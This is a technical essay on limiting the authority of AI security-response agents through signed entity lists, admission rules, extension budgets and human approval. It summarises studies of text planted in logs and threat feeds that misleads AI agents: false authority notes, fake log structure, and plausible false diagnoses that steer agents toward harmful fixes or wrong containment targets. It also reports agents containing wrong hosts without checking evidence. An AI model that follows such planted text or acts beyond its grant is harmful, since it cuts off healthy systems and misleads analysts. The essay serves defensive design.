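| Guessing passwords for SSH, a remote login service | 36 address blocks | Action and target correct |
| Opening a remote command shell | 1 order to kill a process | Correct action, wrong target |
| Misusing a valid account | 4 address blocks | Disabling the user was the expected action |

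The model succeeded 36 times out of 41, but all 36 successes blocked the address of a single simulated attacker. Counted by attack, it got one of three right. In the third attack, it blocked the address that stood out in the log but left the stolen account working, so the attacker could have come back from another address.

Koutidis and colleagues conclude that their controls kept both kinds of error contained. The test is limited evidence for this, because the system was in manual mode, where every action waits for approval, and it carried out none of the 41 proposed actions. The proposals appeared 19 to 58 seconds after their alerts. According to the paper, the server would have rejected the wrong process target because the model had copied it from another field and it was in the wrong format.

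A wrong target in the right format would probably have passed, because none of the checks in the paper compares the target with the incident. For example, the model could have supplied the number of a different running process, or the address of the company's own mail server instead of the attacker's, and either would have been in a valid format. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of action and target remains open to attack.

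Checking whether each target is on the list closes part of this gap. If the response agent asks to reset an employee's uncompromised account, the broker refuses because the account isn't in the grant for incident 4417, even though its identifier has the right format. For processes, the list would have to specify the host, process number and start time, since Windows reuses process numbers. But this check wouldn't have corrected the four address blocks, because the address did belong to the attacker and a reasonable list would have included it.

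### Predicting permissions from the task

Another way to avoid relying on incident data is to work out the permissions from the task itself. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a classifier to do this for office work. The dataset has 600 invented requests from six departments of an invented company, each labelled with which of 15 types of permission it requires, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained the classifier, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

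It did about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model given six examples. Averaged over the 15 types, 89.7% of the permissions it granted were necessary, compared with 84.2% for Haiku. It granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of the tasks, compared with 42% for Haiku, but withheld a necessary one in 21%, compared with 11% for Haiku.

Noyan then weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by how dangerous it is and compared the total with that of an agent that holds all 15. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. These figures also count permissions that the task needed and didn't get, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With both layers, 23% of the tasks lacked a permission they needed. Noyan had decided before the experiments that practical use would require this share to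 be below 10% and precision to be at least 90%. No setting of the classifier met both conditions.

The method might help choose which kinds of action a grant allows. A classifier given the task "contain a compromised workstation" could predict that the agent will need to isolate hosts and end sessions but not delete mailboxes. It can't choose the hosts and accounts, because it outputs only labels from a fixed set of 15, and nobody can tell from the words "contain incident 4417" where the attacker is. Adding the text of the alerts would supply host names, but attackers write some of that text. Noyan tested the classifier only on task descriptions that nobody had tampered with, and expects it to grant too much when somebody has.

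### Protected assets

Protected assets are machines and accounts where a wrong containment would do so much harm that the company wants a person to decide every time, however strong the evidence is. They typically include domain controllers, backup systems, the security team's own accounts and the servers that run the issuer and broker. The company has to list them in a register before an incident and keep the register where neither agent can change it.

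Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes a similar feature, which lets an administrator exempt user accounts, device groups and IP addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft advises against using it because exemptions weaken the protection. The warning is justified because, as Microsoft also points out, attackers deliberately target high-value systems such as domain controllers. The machines a company most wants to exempt are therefore those where an attacker can do the most damage if given extra time.

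An exemption can easily cover less than its owner expects. Defender has several levels of automation for a group of devices, and at one of them, according to the same guide, all remediation requires approval. But Microsoft's setup instructions explain that automatic attack disruption can act without approval at the semi-automatic levels, so a company that chose such a level for its file servers could still have one cut off. Only "no automated response" excludes a group from attack disruption, and Microsoft discourages this setting and wants it used for a limited number of devices at most. Account exemptions have a similar gap. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* specifies that exempting an Active Directory account doesn't affect responses triggered by custom detections, the rules that customers write.

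Unlike an asset covered by these exemptions, a protected asset in a grant can still go on the entity list, with an empty approver field, so that an analyst only has to approve a prepared action. The protection also applies regardless of which rule raised the alert, because every request from the response agent goes through the broker. A company can reduce the delay by preparing a milder action for approval. For critical machines, Microsoft has developed "granular containment", which is meant to block the attacker's activity while the machine keeps working.

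### An admission rule for incident 4417

The rule below requires that a malicious program ran, that the directory confirms a sign-in, and that there is a connection to the rest of the incident. The issuer itself reads this from the logs, using only fields that the platform recorded.

```
admit(e, I) =
      e matches exactly one inventory or directory entry
        at the time of the event
  AND some process p and sign-in s meet all of these:
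        p ran, and the endpoint product judged it malicious
        p started from s, and the directory also recorded s
        e is the host p ran on, or the account that signed in at s
        p raised the alert that opened I,
          or s came from a host already on the list
```

The issuer goes through the candidates repeatedly until a pass adds nothing. It then looks up the permitted actions in the company's rules, here rule-12 for workstations and rule-15 for employees' passwords. For a protected asset, the register lists one action that the issuer may propose, and the approver field stays empty.

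Suppose the logs record three malicious processes. The first started on WS-112 from j.ortiz's morning sign-in and raised the alert that opened the incident. The second ran on WS-140 after j.ortiz signed in there from WS-112. The third ran on FS-03 after svc-backup signed in there from WS-140. FS-03 and svc-backup are both in the register of protected assets.

| Entity | Why the rule admits it | Entry in the grant |
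|---|---|---|
| WS-112 | Its malicious process opened the incident | Isolate, rule-12 |
| j.ortiz | Made the sign-in behind that process | Reset, rule-15 |
| WS-140 | Malicious process after a sign-in from WS-112 | Isolate, rule-12 |
| FS-03 | Malicious process after a sign-in from WS-140 | Isolate, no approver yet |
| svc-backup | Made the sign-in behind the process on FS-03 | Disable, no approver yet |

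Svc-backup signs in to FS-03 every night, so a sign-in alone is not enough to put FS-03 on the list. This sign-in qualifies because it came from WS-140 and a malicious process then ran on FS-03. If the investigation agent also proposes the domain controller that checked these sign-ins, the rule excludes it because no malicious process ran there. An attacker who can run code on a healthy server could still get that server listed on purpose, but would already have some control of it.

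The rule misses some real compromises. Attackers often use ordinary administration tools, which the endpoint product may not judge malicious. Someone who steals j.ortiz's password and reads the account's mail on a home laptop never runs a process on a company host, so an analyst has to add the account by name. This resembles the valid-account attack that the model Koutidis and colleagues tested handled badly. A company that keeps most of its data in cloud services would need a different rule, based on its identity provider's records.

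The rule can also list a healthy machine if the endpoint product flags a harmless program as malicious, and that mistake can affect other entries. If the verdict on WS-140 is wrong, FS-03 and svc-backup also lose their connection to the incident. The issuer should therefore rerun the whole rule whenever an analyst withdraws a verdict, rather than delete only that host. In this case, WS-112 and j.ortiz would stay on the list, and a person would have to find out how a malicious process got onto FS-03.

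## How attackers add names to the list, and how to keep them off

Padding means getting unrelated hosts or accounts onto the incident's entity list. The attacker then doesn't need to steal a grant, forge the issuer's signature or take over the broker. When the response agent asks to isolate a healthy server, the broker finds that server in a valid grant, and the company's own software cuts it off. The attacker may want the outage, or may want analysts to spend an hour releasing healthy machines while the real intrusion continues elsewhere.

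A company that counts only out-of-scope actions won't notice padding in its statistics either. Hagverdiyev defines harm in a way that makes this easy to see. Let q be a request made for task t, I_t the authority fixed for that task, and p the policy that decides what happens to the request:

```
C(q, t)    = 1 if q is not in I_t, otherwise 0
H(q, p, t) = C(q, t) if p lets q execute, otherwise 0
```

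C records whether a request is out of scope, and H records harm. If someone has added a healthy file server, FS-09, to the list I_t, then C and H are both 0 for a request to isolate it, however bad the outage. This definition suits an experiment where the researcher fixes the agent's authority in advance, but in an incident the attacker can influence I_t.

### Forged attacks in 1998

Attackers could turn automatic defences against their owners long before language models existed. An intrusion detection system watches copies of network traffic for signs of attack, and some of these systems also respond, for instance by telling a router to drop everything from the attacker's address. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) pointed out in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that the sender of a packet can give it almost any source address. Many attacks don't need a reply, so an attacker can send packets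 that look like an attack from the company's own DNS servers, which translate names such as example.com into addresses. The detection system then blocks those servers, and much of the network stops working.

The damage depends on how the system responds. If it rewrites router filters, an attacker can use it to cut off any address they pick. A system that only closes individual connections is hard to abuse on this scale.

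Attacks that need a TCP connection are harder to forge because the two computers must first exchange three messages, called a handshake, and a forger doesn't see the replies. This helps only if the detection system checks for the handshake. When Ptacek and Newsham sent an attack without a handshake past four popular products, two reported it anyway. They tested detection but not the blocking that might follow, so the DNS example is an argument, not a test result. They concluded that some kinds of attack may never justify an automatic countermeasure, because anyone can fake them. For the same reason, the admission rule ignores events that an attacker can cause without controlling the host or account.

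### Names written into log text

Typing a name into a field that some program will log is the modern equivalent of forging an address. *LogJack* (2026), a set of test attacks on agents that debug cloud systems, assumes an attacker with no special access. Error messages usually repeat the input that caused them, so any user who can cause an error can put text into the log.

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates this. The tool explores a public website, then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in every field it can safely change, including the address of a page that doesn't exist. Against a test application that imitates a social network, 120 requests left the text in 29 records.

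A name in a log line becomes a candidate for the list if a detection rule extracts it. Suppose the attacker enters "FS-09" as a username on the company's website, and a rule searches error messages for anything that looks like a host. FS-09 then becomes an entity in the incident. The attacker may also be able to insert a line break that makes one log entry look like two, so that the second seems to contain fields that the platform set.

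The issuer avoids most of this by reading only fields whose values the platform determines. AIOpsShield, a defence by Pasquini and colleagues, applies a similar separation to the text a model reads. Before deployment, it sends a marker string through every input it can find and checks where the marker appears in the records. It then builds a template for each kind of affected record. In operation, it replaces the untrusted part with a label such as "User#12", always using the same label for the same value so that the agent can still detect when a name recurs.

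The setup produced 84, 12 and 132 templates for three applications. None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them, but the researchers didn't design new ones to get past the templates. Text would still get through any input that the setup missed. A language model writes some of the templates, and Pasquini and colleagues advise checking them by hand.

Text can also arrive from outside the company. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) warns about public threat feeds, shared lists of addresses that people have reported as malicious. An attacker can submit an entry whose description contains instructions to a language model. Even without instructions, a false entry might add names to the incident's list. If the feed included the address of the company's payroll provider, a rule could raise an alert for every workstation that connected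 to it. The admission rule would exclude those workstations unless the endpoint product used the same feed to decide which programs were malicious.

### Text that changes the investigation agent's report

An attacker can also plant text aimed at the model rather than the extraction rule. The attacker might claim that FS-09 was the source of the intrusion, hoping the investigation agent will repeat this in its report.

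Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how far text in logs can change a model's conclusions. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. They combined these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence, making 48 conditions. For each condition they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them showing attacks such as attempts to inject database commands. They added the planted text to one field that an attacker could control in each malicious entry.

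An attempt counted as a success if the model called the attack benign, left it out, played it down or advised doing nothing. Plain commands to ignore previous instructions never got a malicious entry classified as benign, and text made to look encoded failed in all three tasks. The two kinds that often worked were text that claimed authority, such as a fake note from the security administrator, and text that imitated the structure of the log, such as a fake end marker followed by a verdict.

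| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields marked as data | Fields marked, suspicious words removed | Fields marked, output restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify, fake structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise, fake structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
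| Recommend, fake structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

With 120 malicious entries per condition, Pandey and Bhujang put the uncertainty at about 7 to 9 percentage points either way, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The summaries matter most for padding because an investigation agent's report is essentially a summary. In the undefended case where 96% of the attacks succeeded, the summaries almost never contained an explicit "benign" label, so a filter that looked only for that label would have missed nearly all of the attacks.

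The study used artificial logs and one model, which is already nearly two years old. It also shows how quickly such findings age. Its simple simulator, built from earlier publications on prompt injection, predicted that plain override commands would fool the undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the actual rate was zero.

Pasquini and colleagues tested agents that use tools to diagnose faults in computer systems, not to investigate attacks. They planted text that gives a plausible cause for an error and proposes a harmful fix. One example blames missing pages on an outdated web server and recommends an upgrade from a software source that the attacker controls. They ran five trials for each of the 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful fixes. The agent adopted the attacker's fix in about 90% of these 180 trials. The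 more elaborate agent design with the stronger model, GPT-4.1, still did so in 82.2% of its trials.

Another language model judged whether the agent's fix matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. They also tried ten standard prompt injection phrases three times each in the setting most favourable to the attacker, and none worked. The false diagnosis succeeded because it helped the agent finish its task, whereas the standard phrases were instructions to abandon it.

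The agents also added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, which the attacker hadn't supplied. A human analyst who checks a report about FS-09 and finds the operating system, address and owner correct may well also believe the claim that the attacker controls it.

Pandey and Bhujang counted real attacks that the model overlooked, and Pasquini and colleagues counted harmful repairs. Text that can cause either outcome could probably also get a healthy server into a report, but neither study measured how often that happens.

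*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) provides the closest measurement. It simulates an incident in which the agent can isolate hosts, block internet domains and reset users. Barnes ran four models through 40 scenarios each, all containing planted text, and checked whether the agent used a name in a command, such as a host or domain, that appeared only in that text. This happened in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the model, when the text was written to fit the incident, and in at most 7% when it was a crude override command.

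The models also contained the wrong targets, possibly for reasons unrelated to the planted text. In 45% to 82.5% of the scenarios, the agent took at least one wrong containment action, even though every model identified the real threat when it acted. Only 37.5% to 54.2% of the containment actions came after the agent had looked up trusted evidence about the target. Barnes had no comparison without planted text, so the experiment can't show how many errors an attacker caused. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since had several successors. But they acted without looking up evidence so often that there is still good reason to have the issuer look it up every time.

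Gazani and colleagues have the model review its own response, partly to confirm that it contains an approved action. As they describe it, this check doesn't compare the target with the incident. The format checks that Koutidis and colleagues tested have the same gap.

The admission rule keeps FS-09 off the list regardless of the agent's report, but an analyst who believes the report can still add the host by name. The issuer should therefore show the analyst the result of its own check next to the agent's claim. A manipulated report can also omit a host that the attacker does control, so the issuer should keep taking candidates from detection rules too.

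### Harmless contact and the list of 85

An attacker who already controls a machine can add names to the list through real activity, without planting any text. Suppose the attacker uses WS-112 to try a wrong password on 60 accounts and connect to 20 hosts, none of them among the original five entities. The directory and the endpoint software record this activity accurately. If the SIEM puts the resulting alerts into incident 4417 and the issuer admits every related entity, the list grows from 5 to 85.

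The grant would then include 23 hosts and 62 accounts. With one action per host and three per account, the number of permitted pairs could rise from 9 to 209. The attacker needs only a short script to do this, and can choose the 60 accounts to include the whole accounting department or security team.

The admission rule admits none of the 80. A failed sign-in doesn't start a session, so no program can run from it, and the 20 hosts received a connection but ran nothing malicious. The rule also keeps a healthy server off the list if the attacker copies a known virus into one of its shared folders. The endpoint product may raise an alert about the file, but the virus hasn't run there.

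A cap on the length of the list is a cruder protection, but it doesn't depend on judging evidence, so it still works when the admission rule has a flaw. If the cap is K and the list already contains g compromised entities, an attacker can add at most K − g healthy ones. For incident 4417, a cap of 10 limits the attacker to adding five healthy entities.

The same cap can protect the attacker. If the issuer admits every related entity in order of arrival, the first five of the 80 harmless contacts take the last five places. When the attacker then moves to WS-201 and runs malicious code there, the list is full, and the agent can't isolate the one new machine that needs isolating.

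| How the issuer fills the list | Length after the 80 contacts | Healthy entities | WS-201, compromised afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every related entity, no cap | 85 | 80 | Fits |
| Every related entity, cap of 10, by arrival | 10 | 5 | Crowded out |
| Admission rule, no cap | 5 | 0 | Fits |
| Admission rule, cap of 10 | 5 | 0 | Fits |

Ptacek and Newsham described this problem for routers, which can store only a limited number of filters. An attacker who fakes enough attacks fills that storage with filters, and the system can't block the real attack. The limit on the number of actions in a grant has the same weakness. If the agent spends five of its six permitted actions on healthy machines, it has one left for WS-201.

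The issuer should therefore apply the admission rule first and count only the entities that pass. This makes crowding out harder but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can run malware on enough unimportant workstations to fill the remaining places before moving to the server that matters. A fast-spreading infection could also reach a cap of 10 within minutes, even if the attacker didn't intend to fill the list. When the list is full, the issuer should alert an analyst and show the entities still waiting, instead of silently dropping them. The company can also set separate caps for hosts and accounts, so that password guessing never uses up places for hosts.

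### When the SIEM merges two incidents

Padding can also come from another incident, because Defender merges incidents that have elements in common. Microsoft doesn't publish the exact logic, but *Deep Dive* (pri2agarwalz, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security community blog, lists a shared attacker IP address and similar attack patterns among the possible triggers. An attacker can influence both, most obviously the IP address.

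Suppose incident 4390 concerns suspicious software on 30 sales laptops. The attacker behind incident 4417 sends a crude phishing email to one of the sales staff from an address already recorded in 4417. The new alert shares the sender's address with 4417 and the sales employee with 4390, so Defender may merge the two incidents.

According to Microsoft, when Defender merges two incidents, it moves all the alerts and their entities from one into the other. It then closes the emptied incident and redirects references to the surviving one. Defender chooses which incident survives, even when a user starts the merge. According to Microsoft's *incident resource type*, other software can identify the emptied incident by its status, "redirected", and find the number of the incident that absorbed it in a separate field.

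A grant for "every entity in incident 4417" would be dangerous because the incident can gain entities after an analyst approves the grant. If the broker looked up the incident each time the agent made a request, the grant might cover 5 entities at 10:05 and 35 at 10:25. The agent could then contain 30 entities that nobody had approved, even though the signed file hadn't changed.

The grant therefore has to contain the identifiers themselves and be tied to a fixed version of the incident. A merge doesn't change version 3, so the issuer treats the 30 laptops as new candidates and applies the admission rule to them.

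The issuer also needs its own record of the incident, including the incident's number, version and opening alert. The admission rule starts from the process that raised the opening alert. If the issuer followed the redirect to 4390 and used that incident's opening alert instead, WS-112 would lose its place and the other four entities would lose their connection to the list. If it accepted both opening alerts, compromised laptops from 4390 could enter the grant for 4417. Those laptops may well need containment, but they should have a separate grant with its own limits and approvals. The issuer also shouldn't treat the closing of 4417 as the end of the response, or an attacker could stop the agent by provoking a merge.

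Defender also doesn't merge incidents if one of them is closed or if analysts have classified them differently. The 50-entity limit for a merged incident comes from an older version of Microsoft's documentation, and the current version mentions a maximum without giving the number. A company shouldn't base its own limit on that figure. Even if it still applies, it would leave room for 45 extra entities in incident 4417.

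An attacker might also use the maximum to keep related incidents apart. If harmless contact fills incident 4417 almost to the maximum, Defender can't merge it with a second incident from the same attack, and two analysts may each see only part of the attack. Microsoft now offers manual merging of up to five incidents at a time as a preview feature, but analysts first have to fix whatever prevented the automatic merge, which for an overfull incident presumably means moving alerts out of it.

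Two settings in Defender make unwanted merges rarer. By default, Defender can merge incidents whose devices belong to different device groups, but a company can prevent this. That helps only as long as an attacker can't change a machine's group, for example through a tag set on the machine itself. The company can also exclude individual detection rules from correlation, though this option is still in preview. With either setting, an attack that crosses from one group to another may remain split into several incidents.

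### Taking over an account so that the defenders disable it

The admission rule can't help when the attacker takes over an account precisely because the company will then have to disable it.

Suppose the attacker finds the password of k.lindqvist, the finance director, on the day before salaries are due. The attacker uses it to sign in to WS-140 from WS-112 and runs well-known malware that the endpoint product is certain to detect. The issuer finds a malicious process, a sign-in confirmed by the directory and a connection to a host already on the list. It adds k.lindqvist to the list, and the agent resets the password. The evidence is true and the reset is a sensible response, but the finance director can't approve the payroll until somebody restores access.

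The same trick can help an attacker who plans to encrypt the company's files and wants the nightly backup to stop first. If the attacker runs detectable malware under svc-backup, the company may disable that account, which would stop the backup. An attacker with enough control could perhaps stop the backup directly, but that might attract attention because there would be no containment order to explain it.

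No test of evidence, however strict, can remove this problem, because the claim being tested is true. By contrast, a detection system that checked the handshake properly could reject at least some forged addresses.

The company can make containment less damaging instead. If k.lindqvist is a protected asset, as svc-backup already is, an analyst decides whether to disable it and can take the payroll or the backup into account. The analyst may end the finance director's sessions and issue a new password over the phone, which takes minutes, instead of disabling the account for a day. A second person who can approve salaries, or a spare account for running backups whose password isn't stored on any machine in daily use, lets the work continue while the first account is disabled. The security team needs a similar emergency account in case an attacker gets its usual ones disabled.

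The analyst still has a hard choice, because leaving k.lindqvist active protects the payroll but also lets the attacker approve payments. To use this trick, the attacker has to give up a working account that the defenders didn't know about. A spy who wants to read the finance director's mail for months probably wouldn't do that, but an extortionist who plans to announce the attack the next morning loses very little.

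## Enlarging the list while the attack is spreading

The main practical objection to a fixed list is that attackers move. Suppose that at 10:19 the attacker in incident 4417 uses WS-140 to sign in to WS-201, which isn't in the grant, and starts a program there. The response agent isolates WS-140 a minute later, but by then the program on WS-201 has its own connection to the attacker.

This matters more when attackers work faster. The Japanese news site ITmedia describes an intrusion reported in September 2026 by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker used AI to finish in under 10 hours what normally takes two weeks.

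*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) discusses a similar problem with agents that change while they work. A broad grant gives such an agent more authority than it needs, while a narrow, unchangeable one eventually blocks useful work or leads to constant requests for confirmation. Zhang and Zhang propose fixing a ceiling when the user issues the grant and letting the agent's active authority grow beneath it when specified evidence is available. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling, whatever evidence the agent produces. They give a proof but report no experiment.

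A company can set this ceiling before any incident by deciding which kinds of host and account the issuer may add without asking anyone, and how many. It can't list them by name because it doesn't know where the attacker will go.

### The extension procedure

An extension adds an entity to the list after the first grant. To request one, the agent or an analyst sends the issuer the incident number, the entity's permanent identifier, the action wanted and references to the supporting log records. For WS-201, those records are the endpoint product's verdict on the program and the directory's record of the sign-in from WS-140.

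The issuer looks up these records and applies the admission rule again. WS-201 passes because a malicious program ran there from a sign-in from a listed host. Once the extension has any approval it needs, the issuer writes version 4 of the grant, which keeps the five old entries and adds one for isolating WS-201. From then on, the broker refuses version 3, because otherwise the agent could use the action limits of both versions. The agent has four of its six actions left, and the issuer adds two for WS-201, so the limit in version 4 is again six.

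If the version changes while the agent has a request under way, the broker should return an "outdated grant" error, not a "forbidden target" error, so that the agent fetches version 4 and tries again instead of giving up.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable mechanism for general-purpose agents. A language model writes a policy for the task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, and all others need approval. The issuer doesn't need a solver, because it can compare two lists of pairs directly. Swapping WS-140 for WS-201 would also need approval, because it allows something new even though the list stays the same length.

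Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling changes to an agent's policy on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Without a defence, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. A policy fixed at the start reduced this to 2.5%. Letting the policy change and automatically approving every expansion reduced it to 1.0%. Automatically refusing every expansion did slightly better, and having a person review each one stopped all the attacks. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read. An analyst in a spreading attack would probably have to review a larger share, since most changes to the grant would add a host or an account.

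### Renewal without new names

The grant for incident 4417 expires at 11:00, and the response may take longer. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) proposes a pattern for short-lived agent credentials that separates extra time from extra scope. A renewal gives the agent more time with the same permissions or fewer. The system logs every renewal and limits their number. Artis gives no measurements of the pattern.

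For grants, the two kinds of request have these conditions:

```
renewal:    new.pairs is contained in old.pairs
            new.expiry > old.expiry

extension:  new.pairs contains old.pairs and at least one more
            new.expiry = old.expiry
```

Artis uses a default lifetime of five minutes, so an hour's work takes 11 renewals. Nobody would read every one, so an extra name would probably go unnoticed. The renewal request should have no field for entities.

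Adding to the list shouldn't also extend the agent's time limit. Otherwise the agent would keep its authority over WS-112 for as long as new machines kept being added, without anyone deciding that it still needed that authority. An agent that needs both a longer list and more time sends two separate requests.

### Who decides on an extension

The issuer can approve an extension automatically within a budget, or require approval from one or two people. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Low-risk actions go ahead, dangerous ones are forbidden, and a person decides on the rest. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which deals with agents that run computing clusters, also takes the target into account. Its agents can change a development system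 freely but need approval to change the live one.

The invented company could apply these criteria as follows:

| Extension | If it is a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an ordinary workstation | One person is offline until someone releases it | Issuer, within the budget |
| Reset an employee's password | One person needs a new password | Issuer, within the budget |
| Disable an employee's account | One person can do little work until an administrator restores it | One analyst |
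| Isolate a file server | Everyone who uses it loses their files | One analyst |
| Isolate a domain controller | People across the company may be unable to sign in | Two people |

Automatic approval is fast and applies the same test at any hour. It also acts on every mistake in the endpoint product's verdicts, so it is acceptable only where the resulting harm is small and easy to reverse. An analyst can catch some of those mistakes and weigh an outage against the threat.

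A second approver protects the company against an analyst who believes a false report or an attacker who has stolen an analyst's account. That protection is weak if the second person trusts the first without checking, so both should see the evidence, and neither should see the other's answer before giving their own. A second approval takes time, so the company should require it only for the few protected assets whose loss would stop most work, and one analyst is enough for FS-03.

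### What the decision costs in minutes

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a response system in which a person has to approve every change to the network. In tests, the median time from detection to approval was 6.3 seconds. That shows the software adds little delay, but someone who approves a change that quickly has hardly read the evidence.

The times for the invented company are therefore assumptions. At 10:22, the endpoint product flags the program on WS-201 as malicious, and the agent requests the extension. If nobody isolates WS-201, the attacker reaches another host at 10:30.

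| Who decides | Time to decide | Agent can isolate WS-201 at | Compared with the attacker's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (standing authority) | None | 10:22 | 8 minutes before |
| Issuer, within the budget | 15 seconds | 10:22 | Almost 8 minutes before |
| One analyst | 6 minutes | 10:28 | 2 minutes before |
| Two people, one after the other | 15 minutes | 10:37 | 7 minutes after |

With automatic approval, the fixed list does the company almost no harm here. Approval by one analyst comes just in time, unless the analyst is asleep and takes 25 minutes. If a second person must also approve and needs nine minutes, asking both at once brings the decision forward to 10:31, still a minute late. Each late decision also creates more work, because the attacker has by then reached a seventh entity that needs its own request.

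The agent can still act while it waits. If the attacker signed in to WS-201 as j.ortiz, the existing grant allows the agent to reset that account's password. The reset makes it harder for the attacker to use the account elsewhere, but it doesn't stop the program on WS-201.

### Budgets

Automatic approval needs a limit, or a run of false verdicts could take hundreds of workstations offline. A cap on the length of the list counts a laptop and a server equally. With a budget, each host or account has a weight, and the total weight of the list can't exceed a ceiling.

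Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines such a budget for agents that hand tasks to other agents. It has six ceilings, including one on irreversible effects and one on computing cost. The relevant one here limits the cumulative blast radius. Every resource r gets a weight between 0 and 1:

```
blast(r) = 0.4 * scope(r) + 0.4 * irrev(r) + 0.2 * sens(r)
```

Scope measures how many people and systems depend on the resource. Irrev measures how hard the resource is to restore in the time allowed for recovery, and sens measures how sensitive its data is. The factors 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 are defaults that a company can change. In Muruaga's examples, one user's calendar entry has a weight of 0.14 and a production database has a weight of 0.88.

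An agent p can reach only those resources in its scope that fit into what remains of its budget:

```
reachable(p) = { r in scope(p) : blast(r) <= ceiling(p) - consumed(p) }
```

If 0.4 of the budget remains and two resources each weigh 0.3, both are reachable, but the agent can act on only one. The system therefore has to update the amount consumed before each action runs.

The theorem is that an agent further down the chain can never reach more than the agent that gave it the task:

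```
reachable(p_i) is contained in reachable(p_(i-1))
```

The remaining budget never grows, because at each step the scope can only shrink, the ceiling can only fall and the amount consumed can only rise. This holds only if each agent starts from the amount already consumed by the one before. Suppose an agent has used 0.8 of a ceiling of 1.0 and calls a helper with a ceiling of 0.7. If the helper started from zero, it could act on a server that weighs 0.6, even though the first agent had only 0.2 left.

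The theorem covers delegating authority but not enlarging it. In Muruaga's design, an agent's scope can't grow within a session, so an extension requires a newly signed grant. If every new grant came with a fresh budget, the agent could add one workstation at a time forever. An attack of this general kind succeeded in Muruaga's tests. The system forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending it out, but it tracks them only within one session, so an attack that split them across two sessions got through. The issuer should therefore track how much of the budget each incident has used and carry that total from one version of the grant to the next.

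In this example, incident 4417 has a ceiling of 1.0. An ordinary workstation has scope 0.1, irrev 0.2 and sens 0.4, so its weight is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.2. An employee's account scores 0.1 on all three, so its weight is 0.1. Muruaga counts consumption when an action runs, but the issuer should count it when adding an entity to the list, because the agent can then act on that entity without asking again.

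| Step | Entity | Weight | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | WS-112, WS-140, j.ortiz | 0.5 | 0.5 | Automatic |
| Request 1 | WS-201 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Automatic |
| Request 2 | m.haddad, an employee's account | 0.1 | 0.8 | Automatic |
| Request 3 | WS-207 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Automatic |
| Request 4 | WS-219 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Analyst |

Automatic extension stops at the fourth request, even if the evidence about WS-219 is as good as the evidence about WS-201. FS-03 and svc-backup don't count toward this limit because a person decides on them. If they did count, approving the isolation of one server could leave no automatic extensions for workstations.

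Muruaga's rule is to suspend when a ceiling is exceeded. For containment, the issuer should suspend only automatic extension and leave the existing grant in force. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the agent by reaching one more workstation. An analyst then reviews the whole list and can approve WS-219 alone or open a further budget, neither of which the agent can do.

The result depends heavily on the weights, and Muruaga presents the example scores only as illustrations. The term for sensitive data makes sense for agents that might leak it, but isolating a laptop doesn't expose any data, so a company might leave that term out. Muruaga ran 99 test scenarios with chains of agents, and all had the expected outcome, but Muruaga reports no data from a working deployment.

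An agent can also stay within its budget while taking the wrong actions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* adds a circuit breaker, which hands the incident to a person after repeated refusals or when a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. If alerts keep arriving at the same rate after the agent has isolated WS-201 and WS-207, an analyst should review the incident even though some of the budget remains.

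### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many requests start approving them without reading them. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards institute, call this "consent fatigue" in their August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*. They compare it to an attack in which someone who has stolen a password triggers repeated confirmation prompts on the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. An agent that asks constantly trains its users to click "allow" in much the same way, and their approvals no longer show that anyone took responsibility.

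The NIST post mentions "flight plans" in one sentence, as something AI model providers are working on that could help reduce consent fatigue. ITmedia describes a flight plan as a range of actions agreed in advance, and credits NIST with proposing it along with an automatic stop when an agent leaves that range. The post doesn't propose an automatic stop, and it is a commentary on current practice, not a standard.

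*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan once instead of each step. This approach still suits containment. An analyst could approve adding up to three more workstations in the accounts department to the list until 11:00, provided each one passes the admission rule. The analyst wouldn't know in advance which workstations these would be, so this should be possible only for machines whose isolation does little harm.

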